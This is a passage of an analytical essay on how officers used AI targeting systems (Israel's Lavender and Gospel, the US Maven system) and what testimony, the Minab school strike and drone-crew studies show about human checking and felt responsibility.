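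Abraham usually seeks out his sources himself, so they include more than the soldiers most troubled by the work. He divides them into whistleblowers, who feel they witnessed or committed crimes, and people who see nothing wrong with what they did and are happy to talk, with many in between. GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* reports that some of the whistleblowers joined up because the 7 October massacre horrified them, but soon concluded that they were taking part in atrocities.

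Abraham also chooses what to print. An interview can last six hours, and he tells his sources that most of it won't appear because he is looking for war crimes. An officer's account of patiently rejecting a weak nomination would probably be left out. The military censor then reviews the text and can delete passages. Abraham thinks the reality is worse than what he manages to publish. He may be right, but readers can't check that without the missing material.

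More testimony came out in 2026. Abraham and Rachel Szor interviewed 24 people for their film *NAZA*, disguising their faces and voices. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports some of their testimony. Some of the 24 may have spoken to Abraham before, so adding them to the earlier thirteen could count people twice. Yaniv Kubovich of the newspaper Haaretz gathered other accounts, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises. These veterans talk less about software, but their accounts of finding targets without it are useful for comparison.

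### What an officer could check in twenty seconds

Before the war, Israeli officers called a senior militant whom they could bomb at home a "human target". To nominate one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of the man's rank, find his house and find out when he was there. After 7 October the military extended the category to every member of Hamas's armed wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and B. said that the military used Lavender to fill this gap.

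According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 per cent of them were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind it. Sources said they in effect had to treat the software's output as an order. This resembles Renic and Schwarz's idea of a computer with the authority of a superior, but Lavender had that authority because human superiors had told officers to rely on it.

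The one remaining check was for an officer to listen to the target's voice and confirm that it was a man's, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman's voice probably meant a mistake. B. said he spent twenty seconds on each check, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human".

B. also knew that the check missed cases in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man. He said that this happened often and caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If ten nominations in a hundred were wrong and two of those ten phones were now in women's hands, he would catch those two and approve the other eight, however long he listened. An extra nine minutes would have helped only if he had used them to examine something else.

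At first B. and his colleagues checked more, but they stopped once the software seemed to be right most of the time. This resembles automation bias, but the officers knew the software made mistakes and roughly how many, so the usual explanation, that people trust the machine too much to notice its mistakes, doesn't quite fit. One of them defended the arrangement, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower, so you accept the margin of error and "live with it". Somebody had already made a judgement about the list as a whole, which left the officers little to decide about each man.

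The work on the Gospel sounds similar. A source from the Targets Administrative Division, the unit the army set up in 2019 to produce targets with AI, told +972 Magazine that staff followed a checklist, had "no time to delve deep" and were judged by how many targets they generated. A former officer said someone would look over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

A strike received more human attention than the twenty seconds. B. said that permission still depended on examining the expected civilian deaths, and other people had to find the man at home and choose a bomb. But Abraham's sources told him that this examination used a fixed limit, and B. said that in the first week officers often didn't really count the people in a house.

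The accounts also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Abraham has since said that the check for a man's voice was the only supervision for many months. If E. is right, the army approved automatic use of the list at about the time the bombing was ending. E. and Abraham may have been describing different units, but the number of strikes that followed a twenty-second check could be far below 37,000.

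### The arithmetic of the queue

At B.'s pace, 100 nominations take about 33 minutes. At ten minutes each, they take about 17 hours. The table also shows a queue of 430, roughly the daily average if the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, as it said, and a queue of 37,000, the largest number of people that Lavender reportedly marked.

| Time for each nomination | 100 nominations | 430 nominations | 37,000 nominations |
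|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 2 hours 23 minutes | 206 hours |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 71 hours 40 minutes | 6,167 hours |

Reviewing 100 nominations a day for ten minutes each would take two officers. Six officers on twelve-hour shifts could review 430 a day, although not all those targets came from AI and staff would also have to review names that never led to a strike. Fifty officers could review all 37,000 in just over ten days. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that the Targets Administrative Division had hundreds of officers and soldiers.

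If B.'s "dozens" of targets a day means sixty, checking them at twenty seconds each took him twenty minutes. He presumably had other duties and was under pressure to produce targets, but the number of files alone did not force him to check each one so quickly. Schwarz's argument that a machine's speed leaves no time for moral thought doesn't fit this part of his account very well. He had little reason to spend longer because his superiors had decided that checking the voice was enough.

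But the ten-minute allowance is arbitrary, and the old procedure must have taken much longer. If a proper check of one man takes an analyst a full day, 430 nominations a day would need 430 analysts, and the software would have produced more names than the available staff could check. Whether there were enough analysts therefore depends on how much checking one thinks a death requires. More time may also improve the checks less than the arithmetic implies, and experiments on time pressure can test this.

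### What the officers felt

B.'s remark about coldness is relevant to felt responsibility, but it is easy to quote misleadingly. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

Arkin could quote B. to support his view that machines could spare civilians from soldiers' rage, and Renic and Schwarz could quote the same words as an example of the calm, systematic killing they fear. B. could have meant that killing weighed on him less, or that he no longer had to worry about grief distorting somebody's judgement. Nothing he said there establishes that he felt less responsible for the deaths.

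The other interviews weaken Arkin's case, because the people around the software were not calm. B. said the atmosphere was at first "painful and vindictive". D., another officer, thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had an element of revenge.

B. could still react morally. In December 2023 the military bombed part of Shuja'iya, in Gaza City, to kill a battalion commander, and B. said that officers knew they would kill more than 100 civilians. He found this psychologically unusual and said it crossed "some red line". Yet he also said that in the first week of the war officers were permitted to kill 15 civilians for each junior militant, so seven ordinary strikes could have killed as many. He described those strikes as statistical, neat and dry. This fits Kelman's idea that routine keeps moral questions from coming up, though a single strike that kills 100 people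 might well shock anyone more than seven smaller ones.

Another source added about 1,200 people to the system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen. He said he did this entirely of his own accord and that it made sense to him at the time, but "in retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made." He felt responsible only later. He had also used his discretion freely to put more people at risk, so it would be strange to say that a machine had deprived him of choices.

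One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said it bothered him that the training examples of Hamas operatives included civil defence workers. C., another officer, said you didn't care if an attack fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. Having so many targets makes each man on the list matter less. It should also make it easy to refuse a doubtful nomination, but C. didn't say that anyone refused one for that reason.

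Abraham thinks many soldiers coped by attaching a military purpose to each strike. In +972 Magazine's *One target at a time*, an essay from October 2025, he describes a soldier who helped shell a residential block because a fairly senior Hamas commander might have been hiding underneath. She expected the shelling to kill about 300 civilians. She conceded that it was a massacre but said this had not been the intention. Bauman's idea that organisation puts an act outside the moral domain doesn't describe her well, because she had seen the moral question and had an answer to it.

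Abraham argues that AI makes this answer easier to give because it finds an apparent military target for almost any house. That is plausible, but he doesn't say that this block was shelled because a machine nominated it. Soldiers who took part told him that they probably wouldn't have done it if one Jewish child had been in the building. The soldiers would have been just as far from that child, so they were distinguishing between victims by identity rather than distance.

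Two people in *NAZA* come closer to what the theory of moral distance predicts. One, who had helped to identify targets, said it was "like a video game because everything is done remotely", and another described it as "insanely fun". Asaro thought drone operators did not experience their work this way. But the first speaker attributes the feeling to remoteness, and an analyst working through a handwritten list would have been just as remote from Gaza.

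### Who set the error rate and the number of civilians

The officers describe the acceptance of a 10 per cent error rate as the army's decision, although Abraham does not name the officer who made it. People also set the score needed to become a target. A colonel called "Yoav", who headed the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200, told an audience at Tel Aviv University in 2023: "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

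B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. The software then brought up police officers and civil defence workers, and he thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them.

Lowering the threshold also makes the 90 per cent figure less useful. Lavender would then have marked people who looked less like the known militants, so its error rate probably rose, and none of the officers mentions a second test. The first test may also have overstated Lavender's accuracy. It counted a name as correct if the person was *affiliated* with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police, so a policeman whom the law protected as a civilian could have counted as correct.

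Sources also described limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. One told Abraham in 2023 that under a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike any target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer. An officer who served in earlier operations said a house with that marking would not always have been approved then. B. said the limit for a junior militant started at 15, fell to five and then rose again. A., who worked in a target operations room, said officers needed no special permission for strikes within the limit, and that the military's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval.

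An investigator with access to the files could therefore usefully question whoever raised the limit, the lawyers who agreed to it and the officer who lowered the threshold. Responsibility for the largest strikes may be even clearer. One of Kubovich's veterans said that the decision to bomb buildings in the Jabalia refugee camp in October 2023, to kill the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, went to the chief of staff. The 1,200 names that one source added on his own initiative would be harder to trace, unless the system recorded who had entered them.

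The evidence that anyone has been held accountable is poor. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*, a Turkish broadcaster's summary of later reporting by +972, puts the number of cases examined by August 2026 at about 150, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and reports no trials of senior officers. It also repeats the claim that when the military kills someone the software has marked, it records that person as a terrorist, which would make mistakes very hard to find. The summary is second-hand and openly hostile to Israel, so these figures need support from the military's own records.

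B.'s account is the best evidence that officers approved strikes with almost no checking, but because he is anonymous, nobody can question him about the strikes he approved. Abraham accepts that some of his sources share the blame for crimes. He says that he is a journalist and not a prosecutor, and that without anonymity there would be no story.

### The military's reply

The Israeli military told the Guardian in 2024 that under its directives "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said officers assess each strike individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the military gave a similar account of the Gospel in June 2024, adding that an authorised officer must approve each target.

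Much of the military's account could be true even if B. is telling the truth, because it describes what analysts must do, while he described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the two accounts partly agree, and asks whether anyone analysed and vetted the targets after the machine's initial output. The military did not flatly deny every claim. Its reply, as published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), opens with a line, missing from the military's own web page, that calls some of the claims baseless and others a misunderstanding.

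The accounts conflict on two points. The military denies that it judges expected civilian harm by category, while A. and others describe one limit for all junior militants. The military also denies using AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. But Colonel Yoav had described in a lecture a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. The denial is hard to reconcile with his lecture, though the lecture doesn't show how officers used such a system after October 2023.

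A military source responded to the film *NAZA* in more detail in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. He described five stages: intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation and a reassessment using real-time information. He said the people in the film typically knew only the first stage and could not testify to what commanders finally relied on.

That is a fair objection to an analyst who claims to know why a commander approved a strike. It is weaker against the 2024 testimony, because A. and B. worked in target operations rooms and another source said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. The later stages would also catch a misidentified man only if someone at those stages rechecked his identity. A planner can correctly estimate the deaths in a house without discovering that the militant's brother has his phone. The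 military complains that nobody can verify the anonymous people in the film, but its own source is also anonymous.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in 2024 that outsiders could not fully judge the claims unless the military gave them access to its systems. But the two accounts predict different records. If analysts examined each nomination independently, the logs should show that they opened the underlying intelligence and rejected roughly one name in ten, the known share of errors. If B. is right, the logs should show files open for about twenty seconds, and nearly all the rejected names should belong to people whose phones were being used by women. A written order from October 2023 allowing officers to adopt the list would also support him. If he is right about his own work but lawyers later rejected many of the names he approved, the military's defence of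 the whole process would be much stronger.

### Too many causes and no comparison group

All six Lavender sources said the 7 October massacres had greatly influenced the rules for opening fire. By their account, the army first decided to treat every junior militant as a target, then turned to software because no staff could have identified so many people by hand. Officers were also grieving, some wanted revenge, and their superiors kept demanding targets. Any of these could make a conscientious person check less. The emphasis on speed that Suchman describes came from the people running the war.

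The accounts of Kubovich's veterans show that people could produce poor nominations without Lavender. One veteran said that the military brought in reservists with no intelligence training, who searched for "small fry" and marked anyone displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook. They apparently chose targets themselves, using a crude rule of their own.

Comparing the war with earlier operations doesn't isolate the effect of the software. Sources told the Guardian that in earlier operations several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it, but those targets were a few dozen senior men. By the end of October 2023, the software, the kind of target, the number of targets and the rules had all changed.

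Strikes on senior and junior militants within the same war offer a better comparison. The officer who defended relying on Lavender thought verifying a target was worth an intelligence officer's time if the target was a senior commander, but not if he was a junior militant. If other officers worked the same way, senior targets received more human scrutiny. Yet the military permitted far more civilian deaths in strikes on senior commanders, including about 300 in one attempt to kill a brigade commander, Ayman Nofal. The permissiveness about civilian deaths therefore can't be due only to machine-made nominations, although the software may well have made officers less careful about confirming who the target was.

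Even this comparison is imperfect, because commanders wanted the senior men more and would have accepted more civilian deaths to kill them. Isolating the software's effect would require a comparison with officers who had the same orders but worked from a list of tens of thousands of junior men that analysts had drawn up by hand. According to B., the army had no such list and could not have made one in time.

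## What is known about American staff who use Maven

The Americans who use Maven have given far less testimony than the Israelis who used Lavender. Most public knowledge of the Americans' work comes from commanders, officials who promote the software, the company that sells it, and people who investigated one disastrous strike. These sources describe the process much better than they describe the people in it.

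### One system in place of eight or nine

The Maven Smart System came out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. Palantir, a data company, became the project's main commercial partner after Google withdrew, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command now uses the system, which displays its data on a digital map.

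Maven users can switch different kinds of data on and off. In a demonstration described in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer moved something the software had detected into "a targeting workflow" with a few clicks. The next stage produces possible ways to attack the target, called courses of action. Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* quotes the same official as saying that staff used to spend hours moving detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also helped staff choose weapons for that campaign.

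The official was demonstrating how to move a target forward, and none of those clicks is an approval. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, and lawyers and commanders still review the system's output.

Joining the steps could help or harm the people who make that decision. An analyst who has to re-enter a target in another program gets a second look at it, and this is one of the delays that Renic and Schwarz want armies to keep. But she may also be copying coordinates at four in the morning without thinking about what is there. A shared system could prevent a failure like the one in Uruzgan, where the lawyer and his colleagues didn't know that the commander had already cleared the helicopters to fire.

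### What Manson heard from users and commanders

The reporter Katrina Manson wrote *Project Maven* (2026) after speaking every Friday for a year to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor, an intelligence officer, was furious at having to rely on paper records while roadside bombs were killing American troops. Many others who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan felt similarly let down. They believed slow procedure had led to deaths, and they wanted less of it.

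Cukor also wanted to get around the separation between intelligence staff, who establish what is at a location, and operations staff, who act on it. Manson said much of Cukor's fight was to deliver AI straight to operations. The old separation affected how staff exercised judgement because some people had the job of describing a building without the job of attacking it. If the same few people now do both, they will understand more of the process but may be less inclined to doubt a target they need.

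Commanders mostly talk about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war with Iran. In a video quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), he said that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react. He has also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Neither that promise nor the Pentagon's wording about "appropriate" human judgement specifies how closely anyone must look at a target.

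### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Palantir advertises Maven's effect on staffing. On an earnings call, the company said that 20 people could now do targeting work that had taken 2,000, according to The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*. The comparison probably originated in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the software. Accounts usually identify the 2,000 as the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

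If the figures are even roughly right, they fit poorly with Bauman's view that officials could take part in killing because each handled only a fragment of it. Suppose a staff has 1,000 targets to process in a day. Shared equally, that is half a target each for 2,000 people, or 50 each for 20. Someone who has taken 50 targets from detection to a proposed attack can't easily claim that he only passed on a form. An investigator would also have far fewer people to question.

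But other people still do some of the work of the missing 1,980. The 20 depend on engineers, on the workers Suchman described who label images, and on whoever keeps the databases up to date. Palantir employees also work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. Formal responsibility could therefore fall on a few officers while the knowledge they need stays divided among people they never meet. That would be closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to Bauman's floated responsibility, because those officers would be the obvious people to blame.

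The comparison is too crude to show whether the army lost judgement by using fewer people. It includes staff numbers and output, but not mistakes or what the other 1,980 people did. The army lost no judgement by doing without them if they spent their time moving data between programs, but it lost a lot if a hundred of them were second reviewers.

### A thousand targets in a day

General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (Al-Monitor, 2026). This left roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision, according to a calculation in War on the Rocks.

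This figure is a day divided by a thousand targets, so it would be the time spent approving each target only if one person had approved them all in turn during that day. If fifty people had shared the work, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. Caine also said the campaign followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. Manson similarly told Hendrix that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI."

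CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, an average of about 350 a day. Staff presumably found some of these after the war began, when they would have had much less time to check them. For the first day's strikes, the more serious worry is that a target listed years ago may look thoroughly checked when nobody has examined it recently.

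### The school at Minab

The school in Minab was on the target list for that first day. The fullest account of the mistake is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

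The available reporting does not establish that Maven nominated the school. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether it had, and whether a person had verified the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Centcom declined to comment when asked whether AI had a role. Gupta (2026) writes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that a former senior official warned the Washington Post against assuming that it did, since the site had probably been on target lists for years.

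The Bloomberg account, from September, adds that the wrongly classified site "was fed into Maven" along with other potential targets and eventually became a recommended target for the first day. This suggests that someone considered it a potential target before the software processed it. But the account doesn't specify whether the software or a staff member made the recommendation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cautions that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

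The officials said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials didn't know why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Staff seem to have treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the data were sound, which is a slightly different failure from accepting a machine's wrong answer. An officer could respond to every alert and still make this mistake. Bauman's concept of floated responsibility fits this mistake well, because each party could believe that checking the record was someone else's job, and one of the supposed checkers was a program that nobody had clearly assigned to do it.

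Speed probably made matters worse. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault also shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense One infers from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it, but one mistake is weak evidence for that, especially since people had years to correct the entry.

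The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military procurement office. The databases that should have prevented the attack still listed the embassy at its old address, and the attack went ahead despite an intelligence officer's doubts about the target. The Minab strike alone therefore can't show that software made American staff less careful.

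Staffing cuts also complicate the comparison. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, whose staff checked who else might be at a target. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Officials said that nobody from such a team reviewed the Minab site, although these reviews had become routine, but they weren't sure a review would have caught the error. If approvals became less careful, the software was only one of several possible causes.

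Investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike on a school in Iran, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to consider the attack a war crime. Pentagon officials intended to withhold the full internal report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion.

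Most of this obstruction is unrelated to AI. After the Belgrade bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others within about a year. The Pentagon could name those responsible for Minab too, if its inquiry has identified them. In Pfaff's terms, this looks so far like a failure to hold people accountable, and it is too early to conclude that nobody could be held accountable.

### The approval button and what might replace it

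Five witnesses testified to members of Congress on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university ethics centre, and the commission listed none of them as a member of a targeting staff. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

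She is clearly right about that, since the Israeli officer B. approved targets and said he added nothing. But the button doesn't prove that control is absent either.

The War on the Rocks article argues that the existing model of oversight is unworkable at the speed of AI and proposes redesigning it. It calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgements should stay with people. One candidate comes from British doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. For example, a militant commander might be a lawful target but also be taking part in secret ceasefire talks. The article argues that no algorithm can decide whether killing him is worth the collapse of the talks, so a person must decide and accept responsibility for the result.

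For the rest, the article suggests having a second AI program act as a "live red team" that looks for legal, ethical and strategic objections to each recommendation. Palantir has since built something similar into Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) also reports that Centcom tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

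The effect on operators could be bad even if the effect on strikes is good. Suppose that human reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong nominations, and that a program catches 60 per cent as well, independently of them. Together they catch

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84 per cent.

If the reviewers then relax because the program is checking, and catch only 20 per cent themselves, the total falls to 68 per cent, which is still better than 60. Fewer people would die by mistake even though the officers had become much less careful. Schwarz would object that the officers had still lost something important.

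The improvement depends on the two checks being independent, which they often won't be. If the program and the officer both rely on a database that lists a school as a naval facility, both will approve the school as a target. At Minab the useful information was in another system, so connecting the two systems might have helped more than adding another reviewer, whether a person or a program.

The article acknowledges some of these difficulties. It warns that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning the software's reasoning can use up the time it saved. It also says investigators must be able to reconstruct how a system arrived at a target, as they reconstructed what analysts saw and assumed before an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

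### Casualty figures and missing records

*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) study for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from American operations in Somalia increased after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This is a good reason to doubt confident promises that such software protects civilians. It doesn't establish that the people approving strikes became less careful, because harm could also rise if they approved more strikes with the same care. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and which strikes Maven assisted remains classified. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's role is known. It detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. According to the survivor, they were farm workers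 driving home. The account doesn't include what the commander checked or how long he had.

None of these accounts gives the time that Maven's users spent on each nomination or the share they rejected. Records of the approvals would help to show both. Schwarz and Renic quote a figure of 80 targets an hour, but that is the pace one user could reach, not a measure of what a whole staff did in wartime. Officials have said more about how much people use the software. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Defense Department users went through 20 billion tokens a day, a token being a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes.

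The accounts also include no survey of users, which could ask whether they feel responsible for strikes they have approved, whether they have ever refused one and, if so, what happened. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for legislators to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting.

*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an advocate's account, reports that the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If that is accurate, the Pentagon also can't compare how staff in those operations treated targets nominated by software with how they treated targets nominated by people.

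The army could gather some of the missing evidence from exercises, without waiting for old records. It could include false target nominations, such as a school with an out-of-date military classification, and count how many each staff rejects with and without Maven. Because the organisers would know which nominations were false, a low rejection rate would show that staff had missed errors rather than that the nominations were sound.

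## What studies of drone crews show about distance and detachment

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed the crews of armed drones since about 2010, so there is far more evidence about them than about the people who approve targets from Maven or Lavender. Drone crews also kill through a screen, often from another continent, as part of a large organisation, so if remoteness detaches people from killing, it should detach these crews.

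### The PlayStation prediction

In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned of a "PlayStation mentality" among drone operators. He observed that young people who had grown up on video games were now killing real people with joysticks.

Arguments of this kind often draw on *On Killing*, a book by the former US Army officer Dave Grossman, as *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* explains. Grossman held that killing is harder and more traumatic the closer the killer is to the victim, both physically and in empathy. At the far end of his scale are people who can't see the enemy without a device such as binoculars, radar or a remote camera. He reported that he had not found one of them who had refused to kill, or who had suffered psychiatric trauma from killing this way. (Eatherly, the Hiroshima pilot to whom Anders wrote, looks like a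 possible exception.)

Drone crews can be very far from the people they kill and still see them in detail. Grossman's scale puts a remote camera in the same class as radar, which implies that drone crews should neither refuse to kill nor suffer from it. But he did his research before anyone had armed a drone. A drone's camera can show a man playing with his children, whereas a bomber's radar might show a town as a smear.

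### What the surveys counted

For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues anonymously surveyed 1,084 American Predator and Reaper pilots, sensor operators (who handle the cameras) and intelligence coordinators online. This was about half of the crew members then serving in the units surveyed. Each rated 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from 1 to 5. Forty-seven people (4.3 per cent) met the symptom criteria, which required at least one symptom of reliving an event, three of avoidance and two of heightened arousal, all of at least moderate severity. Seventeen people (1.6 per cent) reached the total score of 50 that researchers use to identify a high risk of PTSD.

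Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, give nearly the same high-risk figure for 1,094 crew members. They appear to be describing the same survey, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the figure. About 11 per cent of crew members reported high levels of general distress, compared with about 20 per cent in 2010. The crews mostly blamed staff shortages, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours.

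Studies have found PTSD in 10 to 18 per cent of American military personnel returning from deployment. Drone crews therefore seem to suffer less than deployed personnel, as the distance theory predicts. But many deployed personnel had also been in danger of dying, so the difference may have little to do with killing.

Pilots of crewed aircraft make a better comparison because they also kill from the air. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 other Air Force pilots on twelve mental health outcomes between 2003 and 2011 (Psychiatric News, 2013). The drone pilots had 60 per cent more problems, according to TIME. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems, they found no significant difference between the two groups.

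This result is weaker evidence against the PlayStation argument than it looks, though people often cite it that way. Grossman would place both groups of pilots far from their victims, so he would expect roughly similar rates. American pilots with a mental health diagnosis also lose flying status until treatment succeeds and the service grants a waiver, so both groups have a strong reason not to report symptoms.

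In Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots had less than half the rate of mental health and behavioural diagnoses found among airmen in other jobs. Sensor operators and intelligence coordinators had about the same overall rate as those airmen, but their rate of PTSD was about a third higher. They may have seen more than the pilots did, or had less to lose by going to a doctor.

Most of these studies don't establish what caused the symptoms. In the survey of 1,084 people, those who worked more than 50 hours a week were more than twice as likely to meet the PTSD criteria, as were those who had been in their posts for more than two years. People who stay in the job longer work more night shifts as well as being more exposed to killing. The researchers did not ask crew members what they had witnessed, and a quarter of the crew members had been on combat deployments before they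 joined a drone unit.

A later survey came closer to measuring felt responsibility. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event over the video link. Of these, 6.15 per cent met the criteria for PTSD. The risk was higher for those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, and for those who had more often felt that they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death. The second association is hard to reconcile with the idea that remote killers don't experience deaths as their own doing, though people who are already ill may also blame themselves more.

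Evidence from outside the US Air Force is patchier. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, found that 41 Israeli drone operators had average depression and anxiety scores well below the levels used for diagnosis. A few operators could still have had serious problems despite the low averages, and most of the researchers belonged to the military they were studying. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, claim that drone operators have PTSD about as often as combat troops. But the figure they cite for US Army operators, 8.2 per cent within two years, is below the 10 to 18 per cent they give for troops who deployed.

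### What the crews describe

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo, who had flown both F-16s and drones, interviewed 111 American pilots and sensor operators for a 2015 study. All of them had killed someone with a drone, and none thought the work was like playing a video game. About 74 per cent reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. More than a fifth reported both positive and negative feelings about the same event. One operator felt elated after a first strike, became sad the next day and took a couple of days to recover, but never doubted that the targets had to die.

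Campo's interviewees were talking to a fellow officer and resented the comparison with gamers, so they had some reason to present themselves as serious. But Peter Lee, a British academic and former air force chaplain, reached a similar conclusion from outside the American service. He had assumed that drone crews must be morally disengaged, but after interviewing 45 serving members of Britain's Reaper crews, 21 former members and 24 of their partners, he writes in The Psychologist that the crews are "acutely aware" of what their actions mean. Lee (2019), in *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations*, quotes someone who had killed both from a conventional aircraft and with a Reaper, and was surprised to have the same physical reaction, a dry mouth and a sick feeling in the stomach. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), based on interviews with French crews, also disputes the view that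 people become more willing to kill as distance increases.

While watching a Reaper crew kill enemy fighters, Lee suddenly smelled burnt flesh and disinfectant, which nobody else seemed to notice. He knew the smells from caring for wounded people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The deaths on the screen felt very close to him, but only because he had that memory, which a 20-year-old recruit might not.

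Former crew members' accounts are the most vivid evidence but the hardest to generalise from. Brandon Bryant, a sensor operator who was later diagnosed with PTSD, said that men he had watched with their families "were good daddies." Heather Linebaugh, who also served in the American programme, said that deaths she had seen on screen kept replaying in her head like a short video. Another operator joked about killing a driver along with his truck, likening it to a supermarket offer.

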